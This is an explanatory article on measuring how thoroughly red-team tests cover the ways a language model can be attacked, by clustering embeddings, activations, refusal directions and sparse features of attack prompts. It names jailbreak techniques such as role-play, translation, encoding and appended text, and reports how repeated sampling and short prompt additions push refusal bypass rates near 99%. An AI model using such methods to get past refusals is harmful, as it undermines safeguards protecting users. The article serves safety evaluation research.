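# Measuring red-teaming coverage by clustering internal representations of attack prompts

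## What coverage means in red teaming

Red teaming a language model means testing it by trying to make it misbehave. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in any AI system. The testers, who may be people or other language models, write attack prompts meant to elicit behaviour that the model under test (the target model) should refuse or avoid. They usually report the share of attack prompts that worked, which doesn't show what kinds of prompt they never tried. Coverage measurement tries to fill this gap. An analyst turns every prompt into a list of numbers, groups prompts with similar numbers, and counts how many of the groups the tests reached.

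The attacks a red team tries depend heavily on its instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from an open call for any harmful behaviour to a single named risk such as cybersecurity. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". A team told to test cybersecurity will report cybersecurity failures, and the absence of medical failures from its report doesn't show whether the model has any.

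Many testers draw on a refusal dataset instead of writing prompts from scratch. A refusal dataset is a collection of prompts used to train a model to decline harmful requests or to test whether it does. *AdvBench*, with 520 prompts, is among the best known. Some refusal datasets also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would appear perfectly safe. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit. One safe prompt is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

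### Attack success rate

The dominant metric in red teaming is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 report a success rate, while only 11 evaluate how varied the attacks were.

A judge has to decide which responses count as successful attacks. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and judges disagree. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, produced by running one attack method on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable under one judge and Llama 3 under another, but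 only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Errors by the judge also distort comparisons in a way that a larger sample does not cure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of error on each, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

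The counting rule matters at least as much. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Some studies count a prompt as successful if at least one of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They criticise a published comparison that gave one method 392 attempts per prompt and the rival method one.

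These are all problems with how successes are counted. A perfect judge and an agreed counting rule would remove them, but the success rate would still describe only the prompts in the test suite, so it would not measure the suite's coverage.

### From prompts to clusters

To identify the kinds of prompts in a suite, the analyst needs a way to measure how similar two prompts are. The methods in this field do this by representing each prompt as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that locates the prompt in a space with one dimension per number.

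One kind of representation is a text embedding, a vector produced by a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, for example, maps a sentence or paragraph to 384 numbers. Computing the embedding doesn't involve the target model, so the method works even when that model's internals are secret.

The alternative is to take the vector from inside the target model. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a starting vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In the notation of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, block i performs two steps:

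h′ᵢ = attention(hᵢ) + hᵢ

hᵢ₊₁ = MLP(h′ᵢ) + h′ᵢ

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, a small network inside the block, then transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers. The vector's value at a given layer is called the activation. Every token has one at every layer, so the analyst has to choose how to reduce them to a single vector per prompt.

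With vectors in hand, likeness becomes geometry. Ordinary straight-line distance is one measure. Another is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which vectors are closer. For example, (3, 4) is closer to (4, 3) than to (6, 8) by distance (about 1.4 against 5), but closer to (6, 8) by cosine similarity (1 against 0.96).

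Measuring similarity between prompts already reveals redundancy in existing suites. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench and found that over 45% were near-identical to at least one other, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Simple deduplication misses most of this redundancy. When *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from AdvBench and four other collections, removing those that appeared in more than one collection eliminated only 27.

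Near-duplicates also weaken the statistical evidence that a clean result provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. This calculation assumes roughly independent trials. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but fewer than 290 of them are free of near-duplicates at the 0.95 threshold, so its effective sample is smaller than 520 by an amount that can't be determined from the total.

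A cluster is a group of prompts whose representations lie close together, and its centroid is the mean of those representations. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, starts with a chosen number of centroids. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned prompts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Zhou and colleagues ran k-means on activations from Llama 2, using 200 prompts of each of four types: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, malicious requests that the model was expected to refuse, and similar requests with text appended to defeat the refusal. Ordinary questions and their paraphrases shared a cluster throughout. The refused requests and the attacks shared a cluster at the fourth block but were in separate clusters by the last block. So activations can reflect how the model will behave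 as well as what a prompt is about, and the choice of layer changes the clusters. The test is coarse, though, because measuring coverage requires telling one kind of attack from another, which is harder than telling attacks from ordinary questions.

It might seem enough to count the clusters in a suite and prefer the suite with more. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows why that fails. Its clustering of successful attack prompts gave 14 clusters under one setting of an automated attacker and 24 under a more aggressive setting. The aggressive setting had produced more successes, which the algorithm divided more finely. Its range of harm categories was about the same, with more of the prompts concentrated on medical and health themes. A count of clusters therefore means little until the list of clusters is fixed independently of the suite. The reference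 set does this job: it is the set of prompts or categories that defines what full coverage would be. Coverage is then the share of its regions that the suite reaches,

coverage = (reference clusters with at least one test prompt) / (all reference clusters)

### Two suites of 100 prompts

Suppose a reference set has ten clusters, and two teams each write 100 attack prompts for the same model.

| Cluster | Suite A: prompts | Suite A: successes | Suite B: prompts | Suite B: successes |
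|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

Suite A has an attack success rate of 40% and Suite B has a rate of 20%, so by the usual measure A is twice as good at breaking the model. But A's coverage is only 20%, compared with 80% for B, and B makes the model fail in five clusters while A does so in two. A developer could fix every weakness behind A's 40 successful attacks, see A's success rate fall to zero on a second run, and still ship a model with the weaknesses in clusters 3, 4 and 5.

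In clusters 1 and 2, which both teams tested, the attacks succeed equally often, at 40%. The whole gap between the headline figures comes from where B spent its other 70 prompts. In general a suite's success rate is a weighted average,

success rate = Σ w꜀ r꜀

where r꜀ is the success rate within cluster c and w꜀ is the share of the suite's prompts that fall there. The rates r꜀ depend on the model and on the skill of the attacks. The weights are the testers' own choice, and an untested cluster has a weight of zero, so its success rate can take any value without moving the total.

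This gives anyone rewarded for a high success rate a reason to stay in the clusters where attacks already succeed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiveR-CT* that training automated attackers to maximise success confines them to a narrow part of the space of possible prompts. They instead require only that an attack pass a threshold of harmfulness, and spend the remaining effort on variety.

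Coverage also has limitations. In the table, suite B has no successes in clusters 6 to 10, but it has no prompts in clusters 9 and 10. It has ten prompts in each of clusters 6, 7 and 8, which is still few: if attacks of that kind worked one time in ten, all ten in a cluster would fail about 35% of the time. A third suite with a single prompt in each cluster would score 100% coverage and could miss nearly all the vulnerabilities. The score also doesn't measure severity. If cluster 1 held the gravest harms, suite A's sixty prompts there might be a better use of a limited budget.

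### From lines of code to activations

The practice of scoring tests by what they reach comes from software engineering. Code coverage, which dates from the early 1960s, is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes. If a ticketing program subtracts a discount when the customer is over 65, one test with a 70-year-old customer executes every line, so line coverage is 100%. But it never follows the branch for customers 65 or younger, so branch coverage is 50%, and the test would miss a bug that affects only those customers.

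Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network learns its rules from data instead of having programmers write them line by line. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold.

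Those networks were small by present standards and built for tasks such as recognising images and detecting malware. Zhou and colleagues applied neuron-based measures to large language models and attack prompts, and immediately ran into problems of scale. Several established measures were too slow to compute, and storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *RACC*: any change in meaning changes a language model's neuron activations, whether or not it relates to safety, so harmless variety inflates the score. They instead measure coverage along a few directions in activation space that they extract from harmful prompts. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses sparse features, which are units that often correspond to a readable concept. It identifies task-relevant features that a dataset fails to activate, then generates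 examples to fill the gap. The method is meant to build better training data, but a red team would want the same procedure for attack prompts.

Each of these moves has made the denominator harder to justify. Anyone can count the lines and branches in a program's source code, but there is no comparable list of the ways to misuse a language model, so the analyst has to build one from whatever prompts or categories are available. An analyst who reports a coverage score for red teaming therefore has to answer two questions.

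The first question is whether the score shows what the tests did not cover. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) gives some reason to think it does. It grouped the prompts of several public safety benchmarks into six clusters and found that the benchmarks emphasise different clusters, which success rates would not have revealed.

The second question is whether testing in the untouched regions turns up new failures, and a good answer to the first does not guarantee a good answer to this one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, evaluated neuron coverage on five transformer language models. The scores tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations by one measure of diversity and 30 of 33 by another. Yet inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the gain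 came from the inputs being new and hardly any from their causing errors. The study measured coverage of neurons rather than clusters of attack prompts, so the result may not hold for clustering. A cluster-based score therefore needs its own test, in which a team spends part of its budget on the gaps and an equal part without regard to them, then compares the new failures found.

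## Choosing the reference set and defining a distinct failure

Coverage is the fraction of reference clusters that a test suite reaches, so changing the reference set can change the score even if the tests stay the same. Suite B in the earlier example reached eight of ten reference clusters, a coverage of 80%. If an analyst adds a dataset containing five kinds of attack that are missing from B, the same 100 prompts reach eight of fifteen clusters and coverage falls to 53%. Readers therefore need to know what is in the reference set to interpret a coverage score.

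### Four kinds of reference set

The easiest option is to pool public datasets. For example, the testing tool in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) loads sixteen red-teaming datasets with about seven thousand harmful prompts. A pool misses anything that none of its compilers thought of. It can also overcount common topics, because clustering tends to split a topic with many prompts into several clusters and keep a topic with few prompts in one.

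Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The average text-embedding similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts but only 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries on two measures of distance between whole collections, so pooling them adds some variety.

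Alternatively, the analyst can start from a taxonomy, a structured list of harms or attack methods, and write or generate prompts for every entry. A taxonomy can include an entry before anyone has written a prompt for it. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers and arranged them under 507 types. Of these types, 106 appear in none of the papers, and the researchers added them from other security literature and by reasoning about what an attacker might do. They also sorted the types into a grid of four attacker goals and six ways around a defence. Three leading benchmarks together test at most 6 of the 24 cells, and none tests attacks meant to disrupt a service.

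A taxonomy can still miss attack types. The grid of Iyer and colleagues has no type for stealing information through instructions planted in external data, although their audit found that two of the benchmarks test for it. Entries can also be too broad. Sixty of the 507 types each include ten or more techniques, and one includes 126, so a single prompt could count as covering all 126. Harm labels can be too broad as well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into separate clusters, such as operational planning and fictional role-play.

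Samples of real user traffic show what people ask. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark cannot show whether its chosen harms match those a deployed system produces, and traffic is the natural place to check. But ordinary traffic contains few attacks. In WildChat, which has about a million chatbot conversations, prominent jailbreak patterns (known ways of getting past a model's refusals) appear in about 1%, according to figures cited by Yu and colleagues. Self-harm queries make up 0.05%, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. The rarest and most serious misuse might not appear at all. A corpus of real attacks would help, but Kaur knows of no large public one and considers building it more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

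A small calibration set takes the fewest resources, and one scoring method uses only 100 prompts. But if a kind of attack makes up 1% of all attacks, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time.

### Gaps that no dataset reveals

If an analyst pools datasets X and Y and finds a cluster with prompts from Y but none from X, then X has a gap. But clustering can't reveal a kind of attack that both datasets lack, because clusters form only where there are prompts. That kind of attack is left out of the denominator, so a suite that lacks it can still score 100%.

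The score also may not reflect a new kind of attack. K-means assigns every prompt to the nearest centroid, however far away it is, so the new attack counts as another hit on an existing cluster.

Kaur similarly argues that a model could pass every prompt drawn from one distribution and still fail on close to 100% of prompts from another, since all its failures might lie in a region that the first distribution almost never samples. Ruling this out requires an assumption linking the two distributions.

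As a partial remedy, the analyst can remove a whole family of attacks from the reference set, such as everything that relies on role-play, cluster the rest, and check whether the removed prompts stand out or fall into existing clusters. Removing a random tenth of the prompts would not work, because near-duplicates would remain in the set. Kaur also wants evaluators to report attack success on held-out families. This kind of test shows how a method handles a missing family that people already know about, but an unknown family could be harder to notice.

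The analyst can set a maximum distance from a cluster's centroid to avoid assigning new attacks to old clusters. One reasonable choice is the 99th percentile of the distances between reference prompts and their own centroids. Prompts beyond the maximum go into an unassigned group for a person to read. Some will be there only because they use an unusual language or format. This method also can't detect attacks that nobody has written yet.

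A broad corpus unrelated to safety can supply regions that contain no attack prompts. Clusters of everyday questions about tax or veterinary medicine would then show up as untested. But many of these regions may hold no plausible misuse, so a low coverage score is hard to interpret until someone decides which regions matter. That decision can't rest on how harmless the prompts look. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that some benign prompts elicit harmful responses and cluster with known unsafe queries.

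### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

To assess how much of the unknown existing benchmarks cover, Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness venues, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a safety-related term. They coded the benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, which happened after 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to confirm this. A second author cross-checked each assignment.

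They classified each benchmark by whether the field is aware of the risk it tests and whether anyone understands that risk.

| Group | Kind of risk tested | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented and already monitored, such as toxic text or a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Anticipated but poorly understood, such as new jailbreaks that an automated search turns up | 33 |
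| Unknown knowns | Documented elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing, such as failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Unforeseen, such as harmful behaviour that emerges among many interacting agents | 2 |

The stopping rule is better suited to finding the range of practices than to estimating proportions, and Yu and colleagues treat the counts as indicative. The last group is also unstable, since a risk stops being unforeseen once a benchmark tests it. Still, 170 of 210 would remain a large majority even if a fair number of the disputed codings were changed. A reference set pooled from these benchmarks would mostly cover risks the field already monitors.

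Three of the ten recommendations concern coverage directly. Benchmark authors should state which risks they leave out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do. They should also extend their tests through open-ended search and outside contributions, and treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as test data leaking into training data, as safety problems. The other recommendations are to justify severity scales, report uncertainty, define harm clearly, use exact versioning, base tests on real use, and revise benchmarks regularly with affected communities.

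The remaining recommendation is to weight results by how often each kind of query occurs:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 81% of a benchmark's sexual-content prompts and 85% of its prompts about violence and extremism. Sexual content was 7.5 times as common in WildChat, so the estimated exposure, as a share of all queries, is 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism. An analyst could also weight reference clusters by prevalence instead of counting them equally. But prevalence alone would give a rare catastrophic attack almost no weight, so the weights would need to include severity too.

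### When two successes are one failure

To judge whether reaching a region was worthwhile, a red team has to count the failures it found there. If it counts every successful prompt, it can raise the total just by rewording the same attack. A distinct failure is instead a group of successful attacks that count as one under a rule fixed in advance. Three rules are workable, but they give different counts.

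Under a same-behaviour rule, two successful attacks count as one failure if they get the model to do the same forbidden thing, such as helping with fraud. This rule is easy to apply, but it can hide separate weaknesses that lead to the same harm.

A same-technique rule merges successes that got past the refusal in the same way. It requires consistent names, which the field lacks. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 groups by merging aliases and duplicates, and one attack had 29 names. Some successes also involve no technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the attacks from a red-teaming challenge into seven families, but adds an extra class for participants who succeeded by simply asking. Treating these successes as one failure would be hard to defend, because the requests have nothing in common except that they are direct.

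The same-fix rule counts successful attacks as one failure if a single repair stops them all. A developer can patch the model against one attack, rerun the others, and merge those that no longer work with the first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a related exercise, in which the developer edits a working jailbreak into many variants and gives them to different testers to see how well patching works. This rule comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but outsiders usually can't patch the model. A crude patch can also merge attacks that should stay separate. If it made the model refuse everything, all the attacks would count as one failure, so the developer has to check that the model still answers harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

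Suppose eight attack prompts succeed. Patch A adds training on role-play, patch B screens a decoded English version of each prompt, and patch C adds training on plain privacy requests.

| Prompt | Behaviour | Technique | Patch that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Role-play | A |
| 2 | Fraud | Role-play | A |
| 3 | Fraud | Translation | B |
| 4 | Fraud | Encoding | B |
| 5 | Privacy | Role-play | A |
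| 6 | Privacy | Translation | B |
| 7 | Privacy | Encoding | B |
| 8 | Privacy | None | C |

The team has found two distinct failures if it counts by behaviour, three by fix and four by technique. If successful attacks must share both behaviour and technique to count as the same failure, it has found seven. This last rule is probably the best default for outside testers, since it needs no access to the model and keeps different harms apart, but the team can honestly report any of these counts if it chose the rule before seeing the results. Estimates of how many failures remain unseen depend on the count the team uses.

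Attacks often combine several techniques, which makes a yes-or-no merger awkward. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use partial overlap instead. For attacks u and v, the overlap ρᵤᵥ is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, ignoring any technique common to every attack. The effective number of distinct successes is

N = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ

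where wᵥ is the estimated probability that attack v passes their tests of reliability. With equal weights, ten attacks with nothing in common count as ten and ten identical combinations count as one. If every pair has an overlap of one half, the ten count as only 1.8.

Results from Timm and colleagues show why a discount is useful. A random search over 1,000 combinations of attack techniques found 63 that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains against the model Grok 4.5. Experts who assembled 500 combinations from the same techniques found 385. Yet across two vulnerable models and the five domains, the success rates of the two searches correlated at 0.93, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts had improved attacks on the same weaknesses. Ten pairs of averages are weak evidence for that, since two different weaknesses can lie in one domain. A team also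 has to avoid summing the counts from different domains, because one attack may work in several.

A novel failure must also be absent from the reference set and from earlier testing. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge novelty against their starting prompts, public benchmark patterns and known attack families. Their automated search found 47 validated vulnerabilities across all six categories in the model GPT-OSS-20B, and 12 of them were novel. When they removed the requirement to cover the categories, the search still found 44 vulnerabilities, 10 of them novel, but in only two categories. The main text doesn't specify when two successful attacks count as one vulnerability, so the totals are hard to compare with those from other studies.

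Claims of novelty also need checking against other names for the same failure. Iyer and colleagues had to correct the labels of 33 attacks that were wrongly marked as new in their data. A report of a novel failure should therefore name the collections the team searched and give the date of the search.

### Prompts that fail only sometimes

These rules treat a prompt as something that either works or doesn't, but the outcome can change from one response to the next. If a prompt produces an unsafe response with probability ρ, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent responses is

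1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

For ρ = 0.1%, this is 1.6% with 16 responses, 6% with 64 and 64% with 1,024.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, measured this effect on four open models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. They took 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks, kept the wording unchanged, and counted a request as a success if any response to it was unsafe. With ordinary sampling, the average success rate was 45% at 16 responses per prompt, 70% at 64 and about 97% at 1,024. The smaller Llama model's success rate on AdvBench rose from 9% to 73%.

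The paper's own method finds these failures with fewer complete responses. It generates 1,024 short beginnings of responses, keeps a subset that is both fluent and varied, extends those, and repeats until 16 or 64 full responses remain. It measures variety by the distance between the target model's activations. The method reached 83% with 16 responses and 96% with 64, and the 64-response version took 8–29% of the time needed to generate 1,024 full responses.

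Some of the success at 1,024 responses could come from the judge's false positives, which matter more as more responses are sampled. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, the same formula gives a false success on 64% of prompts that never really fail.

Even so, the study reveals a weakness in any coverage score based only on inputs. A suite can reach every cluster and still miss failures that more responses to the same prompts would have revealed. When Hajra and colleagues drew more responses to prompts from three automated attack methods, success rates rose steadily, so many prompts that had "failed" on a single response were working attacks.

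Sampling more responses can't replace varying the prompts. On a larger Qwen model, 1,024 responses per AdvBench request produced a harmful answer for only 56% of the requests. With 64 responses per request, a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate from 15% to 99%. With the addition and only one response per request, the rate was 64%.

A coverage report therefore needs to specify the number of responses per prompt, the sampling settings, and whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, but readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

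## Choosing how to represent the prompts

Clustering can only separate prompts whose vectors differ, so the choice of representation affects which gaps an analyst can find. For example, an analyst might have four prompts. Prompt 1 asks plainly for help with insurance fraud, and prompt 2 makes the same request inside a long role-play. Prompt 3 comes from a claims adjuster who wants to recognise such fraud, and prompt 4 asks plainly for help harassing a colleague. Grouping by topic puts 1, 2 and 3 together, while grouping by whether the model should refuse puts 1, 2 and 4 together. Grouping by attack technique puts 1 and 4 together and leaves 2 on its own. The four common representations favour different groupings.

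### Text embeddings

An embedding model produces a vector for each token in the prompt and usually averages them into one, so there is no layer or token position to choose. How close two prompts' vectors are depends mostly on subject matter, so prompts 1 and 3 would probably be neighbours although only one of them is harmful.

This is the cheapest option. The analyst needs only the text of the prompts, and a laptop can embed thousands of them in minutes.

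The errors come mainly from the ways attack prompts differ from ordinary text. A long role-play can affect the vector more than the short request inside it, so prompts that share a script cluster together even when their requests differ. Embedding models also ignore text beyond a maximum length. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default limit is 256 word pieces, so a request at the end of a long attack prompt might not affect the vector. A translated or encoded request can have a vector far from that of the plain version, even if the target model can interpret both equally well.

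### Raw activations

One way to represent a prompt is to run it through the target model and record the activation at one layer and one token position. The model doesn't have to write a response. Two prompts are close if their activations are similar.

The token position matters because each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only a position at the end can reflect the whole prompt. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore read activations from the last few positions. These belong to the chat template, the text that marks where the answer begins. The template is the same for every prompt, so any difference between two vectors there comes from the prompts.

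A representation read at an earlier token position can capture different information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extracts a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and compares it with a direction for refusal at a later position. In GPT-OSS, the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. An analyst could avoid choosing a position by averaging over all tokens, but then a long role-play would again outweigh the request.

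The best layer varies between models. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, compared harmful and harmless prompts in six small models from three families. They rescaled each dimension to a common spread and scored the separation as

GDV = (mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups) / √D

where D is the number of dimensions. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and −1 is already a very strong separation. The scores below come from activations compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

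| Model | Best-separated layer | GDV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 1 of 24 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 4 of 28 | −0.44 |
| Bloom 560M | 5 of 24 | −0.41 |
| Bloom 3B | 6 of 30 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 of 16 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 of 28 | −0.51 |

The best layer also depends on the compression method. For the larger Llama model, it was layer 11 with one alternative method and layer 15 with another. Some studies fix the depth in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses depths of 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the layers, but a depth that suits Llama could be a poor choice for Qwen2. For coverage, a better test of a layer is whether known kinds of attack separate there, on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

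Activations also tend to grow in length from layer to layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing differences at each layer by the average activation length at that layer. Without this correction, a vector assembled from several layers would mostly reflect the later ones.

The analyst mainly needs access to the model's weights. The method takes little computation, since each prompt needs only one pass through the model, and little storage if the analyst keeps one vector per prompt. Each activation in the larger Llama model has 3,072 numbers, so 10,000 prompts take about 61 megabytes at two bytes per number.

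The typical error is to mistake a difference in format for a difference in attack. An activation encodes a prompt's language, length and layout as well as its harm, and any of these can account for most of the distance between two prompts. Prompts 1 and 2 might be far apart only because one is a script.

### Projections onto safety directions

A safety direction discards most of that information. The usual recipe takes the difference between two average activations and then measures how far each prompt lies along it:

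r = mean activation of harmful prompts − mean activation of harmless prompts

s = (x · r) / ‖r‖

Here x is a prompt's activation and s is its projection. Suppose the harmful mean is (5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). The direction is then (4, 0), and prompts at (4, 9) and (4, −9) both have a projection of 4. They are identical in this representation, even though they are far apart in the full space. With several directions, each prompt gets a short list of projections, and some coverage scores use these lists.

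Two prompts are close if the model separates them from harmless prompts to a similar degree. Prompts 1 and 4 could well have the same representation, although one is about fraud and the other is about harassment.

The computation adds almost no work beyond reading the activations, but it needs labelled examples, and the number used varies widely between papers. Joad and colleagues use 32 prompts of each kind, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses 256 pairs, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses 450 of each kind.

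The source of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 harmful prompts that Gemma 2 9B refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. The directions built from these samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a direction built from the larger pool. The average similarity with a direction built from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, was 0.70.

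The choice of which prompts to contrast matters even more. Refused harmful prompts differ from answered harmless ones in both harmfulness and refusal. Subtracting answered harmful prompts instead largely cancels out harmfulness and leaves mostly refusal. The two resulting directions had a similarity of 0.47, so a paper that reports "the refusal direction" without saying which contrast it used omits an essential detail.

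The serious risk is an attack that works because it doesn't register on the chosen directions. Its projections would look like those of a harmless prompt, so the analyst would have no sign that it was a new kind of attack.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder tries to keep more of the activation while making its contents readable. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

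z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ removes negative values and usually small ones. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that one feature stands for. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. In one typical setup, 64 of 16,384 features are active at a time.

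Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the decoder has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation from 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Sparsity favours the single feature. If that feature is active mainly on requests to deceive someone, the analyst can label it "requests to deceive".

Features are activated at each token, so the analyst still has to choose a position or take each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. Two prompts are close if they activate many of the same features. Ideally, prompts 1 and 2 would share a fraud feature, and prompt 2 would also have a role-play feature. The analyst could then see what the prompts have in common and how they differ, which none of the other representations shows directly.

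To find the features relevant to refusal, Joad and colleagues compare firing rates, where a feature fires if its value is above zero:

Δ = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires)

Features with the highest Δ become the candidates. This again requires labelled prompts, and it can miss a feature that fires only on a rare attack.

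The analyst needs the model's weights and an autoencoder trained on that model. Joad and colleagues found no public autoencoder for their Qwen model, so they had to leave the model out of this part of their study. Training an autoencoder is possible but expensive.

### How reliable are sparse features?

If a coverage score counts features, another team should be able to obtain roughly the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Features were matched one to one and counted as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For a small Pythia model, 42% of features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a single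 training run misses features that an analyst might want.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their matching rule is looser because it compares only decoder directions and lets several features match the same one. The 52% therefore isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

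The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them made the reconstruction only slightly worse. As a group, they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, but the autoencoders divided that region differently, which is a larger-scale version of the ambiguity in the (3, 4) example.

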